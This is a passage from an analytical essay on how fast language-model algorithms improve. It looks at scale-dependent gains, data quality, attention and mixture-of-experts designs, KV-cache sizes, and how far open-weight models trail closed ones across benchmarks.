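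The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the reconstructed progress. The reconstructed total is lower than Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold figure by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small inventions might explain the gap.

### How far can small experiments reach?

The 352-fold gain is an extrapolation. According to Ho, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so Gundlach and colleagues extended the curve more than 100,000-fold to reach 2023 budgets. A small error in the slope produces a very large error in the gain over that distance. When they changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction and kept the fit at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a total gain of 6,930-fold from an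 earlier version of the Gundlach paper, about twice the revised figure.

The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better settings might have made the LSTM curve steeper. But the two large changes still accounted for most of the total in every sensitivity test. We can therefore be fairly confident that they mattered more than the small improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, but not that they supplied exactly 88% of progress.

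The share could even be too low. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixtures of experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain was larger and grew with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The studies disagree too much to settle the size of the effect, but they cast doubt on a constant twofold gain.

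Mertens and colleagues provide only a weak test of this idea. They checked whether extra compute became more valuable between 2022 and 2025. The estimated effect of using ten times as much compute rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Even clear evidence of no change would be consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' results, because developers had switched to transformers well before 2022.

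Gains that grow with compute also make it hard to measure how fast methods are improving. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers kept using the same kind of transformer and only increased their compute, their models would appear to become about 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs. The same models would show no efficiency gain over an earlier transformer of the same kind. An estimate such as Ho's, which relates performance to dates over many years, can therefore count the continuing benefit of one old invention as a series of new ones.

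### Better data may explain much of the rest

More recent work attributes more of the progress to data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

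Using both kinds of improvement together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold. Patel and Han describe the two as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the gains in compute don't multiply, and Gundlach and colleagues found much the same for changes to the model.

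These results conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' less than they seem to. Patel and Han's comparison begins in 2019, after the switch to transformers, and measures benchmark scores instead of loss. Carefully selecting text may also help small models most, since they have little room for useless material. Patel and Han suggest that newer model designs mainly helped by letting very large training runs proceed without failures, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

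Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) similarly estimates that improvements to the core training algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, amount to less than a tenfold gain. As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better algorithms, 2.5-fold from better use of the hardware and 8-fold from better data. The total is well documented, but the breakdown is a guess, and Byrnes acknowledges having no experience of training language models.

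Estimates of the overall rate of improvement still vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with Ho as lead author, gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. The result depends heavily on how much Meta's Llama models improved with scale, which differed greatly across the three generations of Llama. In February 2026 Ho's best guess was about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between 2-fold and 50-fold. This guess is higher partly because it includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

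Ho doubts that algorithms alone can explain such fast progress. DeepSeek V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold gain each year would make it about a million times as efficient, yet the two models don't look that different. Better data and gains that grow with scale could both help explain the progress. Ho notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had already made the case for data, but Millidge thinks algorithms have recently begun to contribute more.

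### Spending, experience and scarcity

These findings complicate the view that companies become more efficient by learning from experience. A company that spends more on compute also gains more experience, because it trains more models and runs more experiments. If its older methods become more valuable as its compute grows, its measured efficiency will rise even if it learns nothing new. An experience curve would then count some gains from spending as gains from learning. This adds to the usual difficulty of separating the effects of experience from those of time.

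Methods that help only at large scale are also harder to discover for a developer with few chips. At 10²⁰ operations, a better balance of model size and data saves so little compute that researchers running a modest experiment could easily miss it. A shortage of chips might still lead researchers to methods that work well at small scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found so many methods that favour large scales because they expected to have ever more compute. If so, developers who expected a lasting shortage might have found different methods. Nobody has tested this, but it could reconcile the scarcity account with Gundlach and colleagues' results.

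The reconstruction gives more support to the shared-limits account. Google published the transformer and DeepMind published the better balance of model size and data, so every developer could adopt both. But on Gundlach and colleagues' curves, ten times the compute cuts an LSTM's reducible loss by 14% and a transformer's by 19%, so the developers with the most compute gained the most from switching to transformers.

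This makes the short lag of followers with little compute more surprising. Mertens and colleagues' equation predicts that if a leader scores 85%, a follower with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods will score only about 72%. To match the leader, the follower would have to use its compute ten times as efficiently. Differences of that size are common among models in the dataset, but the equation can't show whether they come from original methods, better data, distillation or training aimed at the benchmark. To separate these causes, researchers would need to count the teacher model's compute as well as the student's, count only the parameters a model uses for each token, and test the models on questions their developers have never seen.

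## What architecture choices reveal

When a developer releases a model's weights, it also reveals the model's design as of a known date. We can use these releases to check whether developers short of chips adopted each cost-saving design first, as the scarcity account predicts, or whether developers with many chips and those with few adopted it at about the same time, as the shared-limits account predicts. If developers learned a design from someone else's publication, as the learning account with large spillovers implies, later adopters should also reproduce details they could easily have changed.

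### How the designs save memory and computation

For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights, and averages the values using those weights. The layer does this in many parallel "heads", and in the original design every head has its own keys and values. The KV cache stores all these keys and values, so both the cache and the number of comparisons grow with the length of the text.

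Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) explains that an earlier method, in which all the heads shared a single set, reduced quality. That method also saved less memory than expected on large systems, because every chip needed its own copy of the shared set.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores one compressed list of numbers per token, from which the model can recover different keys and values for each head. A small extra list records the token's position. However, the method requires specially written chip software and a non-standard system for serving the model, according to *Virtual Head Attention* (2026).

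Sparse attention keeps the whole cache but uses only part of it at a time. In DeepSeek's version, a small component called an indexer gives each earlier token a rough score, and the full calculation covers only the highest-scoring tokens. This saves arithmetic and memory reads, but hardly any storage, and the model can miss a relevant token that the indexer ranks too low. In sliding-window attention, which is simpler, a layer uses only the last few hundred or few thousand tokens and can discard the rest, so it has no direct access to anything older.

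Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size memory that the layer updates at every token. The computation per token stays constant however long the text becomes, but the layer can no longer look up an individual earlier token exactly. Most developers who use linear attention therefore build hybrids that keep ordinary attention in some layers. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) reports that using one ordinary layer for every three linear ones cuts memory use at 128,000 tokens about fourfold.

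Mixtures of experts reduce arithmetic but not memory use, since every expert must still be stored. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes another drawback besides communication between chips: popular experts can become overloaded while others get too little training.

### The KV cache of two models

The size of the cache follows from a model's published dimensions:

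cache per token = layers × numbers stored per layer × bytes per number

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and 128 query heads, which share eight sets of keys and values, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each key or value has 128 numbers, which is the model's width of 16,384 divided by its 128 heads. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and stores a compressed list of 512 numbers plus 64 for position.

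| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 126 |
| Numbers stored per layer | 512 + 64 = 576 | 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 |
| Bytes per number | 2 | 2 |
| Cache per token | 70,272 bytes | 516,096 bytes |
| Cache for 100,000 tokens | 7.0 GB | 51.6 GB |

Llama's cache is 7.3 times as large. Latent attention accounts for a factor of about 3.6, and the other factor of 2.1 comes from Llama having twice as many layers.

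Meta also shrank Llama's cache, though by less than DeepSeek did. If each of Llama's 128 heads had stored its own keys and values, the cache would have been 16 times as large. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates a 57-fold saving over ordinary attention for DeepSeek-V3. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek but still adopted grouped-query attention to speed up its models and shrink their caches, as the shared-limits account predicts. DeepSeek's larger saving fits the scarcity account only if DeepSeek pursued it because of the chip shortage.

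Zhao and colleagues give a more general reason. They estimate that the memory language models need grows by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of fast memory grows by less than 50%. Every developer faces that problem. The export rules that led to the H800 slowed the connections between chips, and latent attention does little to help with that.

### Mixture of experts began at a company with plenty of chips

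The idea of combining expert networks dates from 1991, but in the original version every expert processed every input, so it saved no computation. In 2017, Google researchers ran only a few experts per input. In 2020, Google's GShard put experts into a transformer with more than 600 billion parameters, trained on 2,048 of the company's own chips. In 2021, the Switch Transformer used one expert per token. A shortage of chips therefore can't explain why Google developed this design, although even Google had reason to use each chip more efficiently.

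Smaller companies did much to popularise the mixture-of-experts design among open-weight models. Mistral's Mixtral, released in December 2023, has eight large experts per layer and uses two for each token. In January 2024 DeepSeek proposed splitting the experts into many smaller ones and adding "shared" experts that process every token, and it used both changes in DeepSeek-V2 that May. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released two months later, still used all its parameters for every token, and Meta didn't switch until Llama 4 in April 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has 128 experts per layer and uses four for each token.

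By 2026 the mixture-of-experts design was standard. In Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, which records the structure of open-weight models up to late November 2026, every model from that year with more than 33 billion parameters uses it.

Developers also had good reason to follow DeepSeek in using smaller experts. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares two models with the same total size and the same number of parameters used per token. One had 32 experts and used two at a time, while the other had 128 smaller experts and used eight. After training on 500 billion tokens, the model with smaller experts scored 24.1 on a mathematics benchmark, against 19.6 for the other, and 32.5 against 29.7 on a coding benchmark. They were nearly level on a general knowledge test. MiniMax then built M2 with 256 experts and used eight at a time, the same numbers DeepSeek had chosen for V3.

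Other developers use different numbers of experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses six of 384 experts plus a shared one, Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 plus two shared ones, and a large Meta model from October 2026 uses eight of 256 with no shared expert. But all three use between 3% and 5% of their parameters for each token. This similarity looks more like the result of a common limit than of imitation, since a developer that only copied would have had little reason to change the number of experts.

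### Latent and sparse attention spread from DeepSeek

Latent attention has a much clearer origin. DeepSeek introduced it with V2 in May 2024, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 used it in July 2025. Some developers followed DeepSeek's design closely. Dividing Raschka's cache figures by the number of layers shows that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Meituan's LongCat-Next and a 105-billion-parameter model from the Indian developer Sarvam all store 576 numbers per token in each layer, as DeepSeek-V3 does. Kimi K2.5 also has 61 layers, like V3, so their caches are the same size.

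The hardware doesn't require 576. By the same calculation, a 119-billion-parameter model that Mistral released in March 2026 stores 320. The repeated use of 576 is strong evidence that developers worked from DeepSeek's publications, but it doesn't show that 576 is the best choice. Latent attention needs special software, so anyone who reuses DeepSeek's code has a practical reason to keep DeepSeek's dimensions.

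Sparse attention spread faster. DeepSeek released an experimental version of V3.2 with its sparse attention in September 2025, and other developers soon followed:

| Release | Model | Layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5 | All 78 |
| 28 August 2026 | Tencent's 770-billion-parameter model | All 78 |
| 29 October 2026 | Mistral's trillion-parameter model | All 72, in a modified form |
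| 4 November 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 of 93 |
| 5 November 2026 | Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash | 6 of 43 |

Small details recur here too. Tencent, Mistral and Moonshot all set the indexer to select 2,048 tokens. The number may have technical advantages, since MiniMax's separate method also selects 2,048 tokens, in 16 blocks of 128. But StepFun, another Chinese developer, selects 4,096 tokens, in 512 blocks of eight.

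Tencent's change shows how quickly a wealthy company can replace its own design. Its 295-billion-parameter model from April 2026 used grouped-query attention, with a cache of 320 KiB per token (1 KiB is 1,024 bytes). Four months later, its much larger model had a cache of 93 KiB per token. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro without pretraining a new model. It converted the ordinary latent attention layers of Kimi K3, trained the model further, and released it just over three months after Kimi K3's weights.

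DeepSeek also borrows from other developers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits OpenAI, among others, for attention sinks, which let an attention head give little weight to all earlier tokens. Moonshot's form of linear attention, Kimi Delta Attention, appeared in a model from the South Korean company Upstage in July 2026 and in Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash in August. These exchanges fit the learning account with large spillovers better than either of the other two accounts, and they make it hard to attribute the designs now in use to any one company's circumstances.

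### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax's architecture choices only partly fit the scarcity account, which would predict the leanest possible models from a company that spends far less on computing than the leading American companies. MiniMax-Text-01, from January 2025, fit that prediction by combining linear attention with ordinary attention. But M2, from October 2025, used full attention with grouped queries in all 62 layers. Its cache is 248 KiB per token, 3.6 times that of DeepSeek-V3.

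*The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives several reasons for the reversal. On standard benchmarks, the earlier hybrid had seemed as good as full attention, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires a model to connect several facts. MiniMax designed substitute tests to catch such problems early, but couldn't rely on them to predict performance in larger models or on new kinds of task.

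The available software was also less mature. Linear attention was sensitive to low-precision storage and lacked built-in support for reusing input the system had already processed. It was unclear how to combine linear attention with speculative decoding, in which a small add-on drafts several tokens for the main model to check at once. A design that saves arithmetic in theory can therefore save much less in a real service.

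MiniMax also tested sliding windows in some of M2's layers. The changed model matched the original on general knowledge and mathematics but did much worse with long inputs. At 128,000 tokens, it scored 72 on a test of finding the most common words, compared with 90 for the original. After further training, it scored 21.0 on one customer-service test, compared with 32.5 for the original, though it beat the original on another.

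These published figures cover only sliding windows. For linear attention, MiniMax describes the weakness without giving numbers, but other research supports its account. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that several kinds of hybrid, after training, could not reliably connect two facts without writing out the intermediate step. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) concludes from a mathematical proof that adding linear layers helps little with tasks that chain several steps inside the model. Reasoning models can partly avoid this problem by writing out their steps.

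Other developers were moving in the opposite direction. *Every Attention Matters* (2025), published the month M2 was released, presents a hybrid called Ring-Linear-2.0 and describes linear attention as a viable and much more efficient alternative. Alibaba adopted a hybrid with three linear layers for every ordinary one in its main Qwen series in February 2026, and Moonshot used the same ratio in Kimi K3. Chinese developers with access to similar hardware and research made opposite choices at about the same time, which is hard to explain if shared limits allow only one good design.

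MiniMax kept working on attention that needs less computation. M3, from June 2026, uses the company's own form of sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with grouped-query attention in a 109-billion-parameter model. Benchmark results were similar, but sparse attention reduced attention's arithmetic per token 28-fold at a million tokens of context. On H800 chips, the model generated text 7.6 times as fast. The researchers built the method on grouped-query attention to reuse existing software, which addressed one of MiniMax's main complaints about linear attention. M3's successor, released in October, uses sparse attention in every layer.

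The episode gives some support to the learning account. MiniMax discovered the hybrid's weakness only by training it at a large scale, and a competitor would not have seen it in the benchmark scores. The episode also gives reason for caution about newer hybrids, because their developers may be relying on tests that miss the same fault. Money and chips mattered less directly. MiniMax chose a form of attention that uses more compute because it valued the quality. It saved compute elsewhere by using only 9.8 billion of M2's 230 billion parameters for each token.

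### Different designs, similar scores

Attention designs are becoming more varied. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classified 58 publicly documented designs from 14 families of models. None of the six designs from 2022 and 2023 mixed kinds of attention, but nine of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 did, as did 17 of the 27 from 2026. The sample covers only a selection of designs, but it contradicts the idea that developers are settling on one kind of attention.

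Three models from April 2026 show how far designs can differ when results are close:

| Model | Release | Parameters (used per token) | Attention | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 744 billion (40 billion) | Latent and sparse | 107 KiB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Latent | 69 KiB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 April | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | Compressed, partly sparse | 10 KiB |

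DeepSeek judged V4-Pro to be on par with the other two on public tests of agents, yet GLM-5.1's cache is 11 times as large. (The V4-Pro figure covers only the part of the cache that keeps growing.)

V4-Pro keeps its cache small by merging tokens into groups and storing one entry per group, whereas latent attention stores one compressed entry for every token. Some layers merge small groups and use only the most relevant entries. Others merge groups of 128 tokens and use all the entries. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens unmerged, because nearby text usually matters most. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% of V3.2's cache and 27% of its arithmetic per token.

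DeepSeek went further in V4.1-Flash, released in September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a network of 20 encoder layers followed by 20 decoder layers. By Raschka's figures, the model uses 8 billion parameters per input token and 16 billion per output token, and its cache grows by about 3 KiB per token.

Kimi K3 reduces cache memory in another way. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, whose memory doesn't grow with context length, and 24 use latent attention. Each latent attention layer stores 1,152 bytes per token, so the cache grows by 27 KiB per token. A million tokens take about 28 GB, compared with 70 GB for a model with V3's dimensions and 10 GB for V4-Pro.

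Both companies also redesigned the residual connections, which in an ordinary transformer add each layer's output to a single running total. V4-Pro has four parallel totals and limits how they mix to keep signals from growing out of control. In Kimi K3, each layer learns how much weight to give earlier parts of the network. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that Moonshot grouped K3's layers into eight blocks, so even the deepest layers draw on at most nine sources. In Moonshot's experiments, this method matched standard connections with 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

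Architecture may matter little among the designs that developers choose to release. In *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, Raschka judges that quality seems to depend largely on data and training methods, and that most new designs aim to reduce the resources needed to process long inputs. Meta attributed Llama 3's improvement mainly to better data and larger scale. But MiniMax's rejected versions of M2 were noticeably worse on long inputs. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* also reports large losses in reasoning and retrieval after converting an existing model to sliding windows or latent attention, although a model that uses either from the start may do much better.

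There are probably several good designs among many worse ones. Tan and colleagues found that all eleven leading open-weight models they compared in September 2026 could still look up individual stored entries from earlier text in at least some layers. Developers have found many ways to do this with fewer resources. The limits that developers share seem to rule out some designs without forcing everyone to use the same one.

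Nobody has measured how close the good designs are. DeepSeek changed V4's data, optimizer and residual connections along with its attention, and Raschka notes that its report includes no test that separates the effects of these changes. A fair comparison would require training models with each kind of attention on the same data and with the same compute, then testing them on long, multi-step tasks. Until someone does this at a large scale, similar scores could mean that the designs are equally good, or that better data has made up for a weaker design.

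### What release dates can't settle

The published designs leave out most of the richest developers' best models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely disclose how they build theirs. DeepSeek was the first to publish latent attention, but another developer may have used something like it earlier. OpenAI's gpt-oss is only a partial guide to the company's closed models. Meta adopted mixtures of experts later than DeepSeek, as the scarcity account predicts, but one company isn't enough to establish a pattern.

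Once DeepSeek had published latent attention, Moonshot had little reason to look for an alternative, so we can't tell whether it would have found the same design on its own. The different methods developers use to keep the cache small are more informative. DeepSeek merges tokens, Moonshot relies on linear layers, and Nvidia mostly uses Mamba-2, another method with a fixed-size memory. The developers share a goal, which suggests a common pressure, but their solutions differ too much to be explained by simple copying.

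Rich developers also have reasons to save memory. The more customers a company has, the more it gains from a smaller cache. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June 2026, has a cache of 12 KiB per token, about a twentieth of the 248 KiB in MiniMax's M2.7 from March. Nvidia sells AI chips, so a chip shortage is probably not why it chose this design. Developers may also save memory because their users' devices have little of it. In one of Google's small Gemma 4 models for phones and other devices, 20 of the 35 layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers. Raschka calculates that this saves 2.7 GB at 128,000 tokens.

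Features that deal with slow connections during training are a better test of the scarcity account, because the export rules restricted those connections directly. V4 drops V3's limit of four servers per token. DeepSeek redesigned how it spreads work across chips and found that moving data between V4's experts took less time than the calculations, so the chips could do both at once. It now advises chipmakers that faster connections bring diminishing returns beyond a certain point. If the export rules contributed to V3's four-server limit, their effect on the design ended when DeepSeek's engineers found a better way to organise the work.

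## What the remaining quality gaps reveal

Published designs can't show how much of the followers' success comes from efficiency, copying or easy tests. The number of months or years by which followers still trail the leaders gives a rough measure of the combined effect of all three. The kinds of test where they trail most, and whether the lag is growing or shrinking, help to separate the three.

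### What lag should a tenfold compute gap produce?

Suppose a follower always has a tenth of the leader's training compute. Assume that both companies increase their compute 4.1-fold a year, and that techniques available to both make each operation three times as effective each year. Effective compute then grows 12.3-fold a year for both, rather than 14-fold as in the earlier example, and the same calculation applies:

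lag in years = log(effective compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

For a tenfold gap, this gives a lag of log 10 ÷ log 12.3 years, or about 11 months. In early 2026, Epoch AI measured an average lag of only four months, which corresponds to an effective gap of 12.3^(4/12), or 2.3-fold. The follower therefore seems to get about 4.3 times as much out of each operation as the leader, whether through better methods, copying or easy tests.

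The calculation assumes that the compute gap stays constant, that shared techniques reach both companies at the same time, and that equal effective compute produces equal scores. The growth rates are uncertain too, so it is worth trying others:

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from shared techniques | Lag implied by a tenfold compute gap | Effective gap implied by a four-month lag | Factor left to explain |
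|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 3-fold | 11.0 months | 2.3-fold | 4.3 |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 10.2 months | 2.5-fold | 4.1 |
| 5-fold | 10-fold | 7.1 months | 3.7-fold | 2.7 |
| None | 10-fold | 12.0 months | 2.2-fold | 4.6 |

The fivefold growth in compute comes from the International AI Safety Report, and the tenfold gain from techniques is Anson Ho's best guess from February 2026. The last row reflects Ho's remark that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute. If techniques improved 50-fold a year, the top of Ho's range, and compute grew fivefold, the factor left to explain would fall to 1.6.

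The size of the compute gap matters just as much, because doubling it doubles the factor left to explain. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so its gap with each company alone was even larger. But that spending covers experiments and serving as well as training runs.

Comparing two models with nearly the same score avoids the need to know how fast compute grows. Epoch's dataset gives Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, a capability score of 142.0 and an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations of training compute. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 142.2 three months later with 4.0 × 10²⁴, about an eighth as much. If shared techniques reduce the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, they would account for a factor of 1.3 over three months, leaving a gap of about sixfold. Both scores are uncertain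 by several points and this is only one pair, but sixfold is of the same order as the fourfold estimate.

### Followers trail further on unfamiliar tests

Training a model on a rival's answers improves it most on the kinds of questions those answers cover. If followers copy answers to a narrow range of questions, they should trail the leaders by less on well-known tests than on unfamiliar ones.

Results from 17 benchmarks fit this prediction. In 2026 the best open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind the best closed models on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones, whose questions are not openly available. The lag on each benchmark was the time from when a closed model first passed a certain score, such as 40%, to when an open-weight model passed it.

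At 12.3-fold growth a year, the extra four months on private tests correspond to a 2.3-fold difference in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than half of the 4.3-fold factor.

However, developers would produce the same pattern if they tuned their models for public tests without copying anyone. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes Chinese open-weight developers as slightly more focused on benchmark scores than American closed ones, because they need to be seen keeping up to raise money and win users. Closed models also tend to be more robust than open-weight models with similar scores. A developer with many paying customers sees a wider range of real problems and can use reinforcement learning to turn that experience into better models. A gap on unfamiliar tasks may therefore reflect the leaders' experience as much as the followers' copying.

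The private tests also cover different subjects. They include FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. All three benchmarks classed as reasoning tests were private, so followers may simply be weaker at reasoning. The testing may also exaggerate the private gap. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software can slightly degrade the results. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath material, which could have raised closed models' scores. A cleaner comparison would take one set of questions, publish a random half, and see whether the gap on the published half shrank over the following year.

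Cybersecurity tests allow a partial check. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 level with the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. Few developers probably had much reason to train for a test in which models reason about 60 photos of IKEA furniture during assembly, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on that test too.

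The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the same models on short and long tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it was nearly seven months behind. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not a leader in cybersecurity even when it was new.

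These are AISI's own tests, so an unfamiliar test doesn't always produce a long lag. Task length also seems to matter. Narrow copying could explain this, since a model that has learned individual skills from examples may not have learned to recover from mistakes over many steps. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it plans poorly.

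Using the original assumptions, the different lags leave very different amounts to explain:

| Test | Lag | Effective compute gap | Factor left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index, generous rule | 4 months | 2.3-fold | 4.3 |
| Epoch's general index, strict rule | 6 months | 3.5-fold | 2.9 |
| Epoch's cybersecurity index | 6–7 months | 3.5- to 4.3-fold | 2.3–2.9 |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 5.3- to 8.1-fold | 1.2–1.9 |

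If the private benchmarks are the best guide, open-weight developers are only slightly closer to the leaders than their compute alone would put them. Either distillation or modestly better methods could then explain the whole difference. The conversion is crude because it assumes that capability grows with effective compute in the same way in every subject. But it shows that whether followers look extraordinarily efficient depends heavily on which tests one believes.

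### Why estimates of the trend disagree

The strongest claim that followers are catching up comes from the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and uses a different set of benchmarks for each. It measures how long an open-weight model took to match the first closed model of each era, and concludes that this time has halved with each era.

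The last two columns below come from their figures for how often the leading developers released models. The 17 months in the first row start with GPT-3.5 Turbo's release in March 2023.

| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken | Average time between leaders' releases | Leaders' releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
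| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

Followers reached a fixed target faster with each era, but leaders also released models more often, so followers were at least as many releases behind in the third era as in the first. The shorter wait helps customers who are content with last year's capabilities but changes little for those who always want the best model.

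Three eras is also a small sample, and the result depends on which model is the target. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose for the third era, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.2 as the target, the catch-up time fell by less than a third from the second era to the third. In the first era, DeepSeek V3 came within two points of GPT-4o about seven months after GPT-4o's release, less than half the 17 months that Llama took to catch GPT-3.5 Turbo.

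Measurements against the moving frontier are less encouraging. Epoch's average lag rose from three months to four between its two studies. On the 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has since widened on both public and private tests. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, judged the gap steady at about six months and expected it to stay between six and nine. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, but the later figure covers only two open-weight models.

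The choice of dates can also create a trend. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The gap will appear to shrink rapidly if the comparison starts when it was wide, and to grow if it starts when it was narrow.

The choice of index has an equally large effect. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) compares the two most popular indices and finds that Moonshot's Kimi K3, when announced, was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American leaders on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Trend lines fitted to the first index have Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, while those fitted to the second never cross.

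Artificial Analysis's index gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding tasks. Lambert expects open-weight models to stay closest in coding, because developers can train on public code and check automatically whether a program works. The index is also capped at 100, which makes progress near the top look slower. Correcting for the cap didn't remove the faster recent growth that scaling01 found at Moonshot and Z.ai, so the mix of tests probably matters more than the cap.

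In November 2026, Ahmed warned of a future lag of up to nine months. The warning came a day after The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies. One of them said American developers' improving safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for delays to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. A new American rule also restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

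Longer intervals between releases would raise the average lag even if each new model came as close to the leaders as before. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights. If every Moonshot model started about three months behind and the company released one every six months, its lag would grow from three months to nine before each new release, for an average of six. With a year between releases, the average would be nine months.

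The two restrictions should eventually help to distinguish the effects of copying from those of a chip shortage. GLM-5.5 was due in November, and the chip rule took effect only on the 19th, so the first part of the model's delay points to distillation. Any delay from now on could have either cause. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, a redesign of an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says that it matches models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, GLM-5.4 would be a good candidate for an invention prompted by scarcity, since Z.ai produced it while its larger model was delayed.

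A lag that widens for a few years would not refute the shared-limits account either, because the gap in Gundlach and colleagues' model grows before it shrinks.

### What Kimi K3 does and doesn't prove

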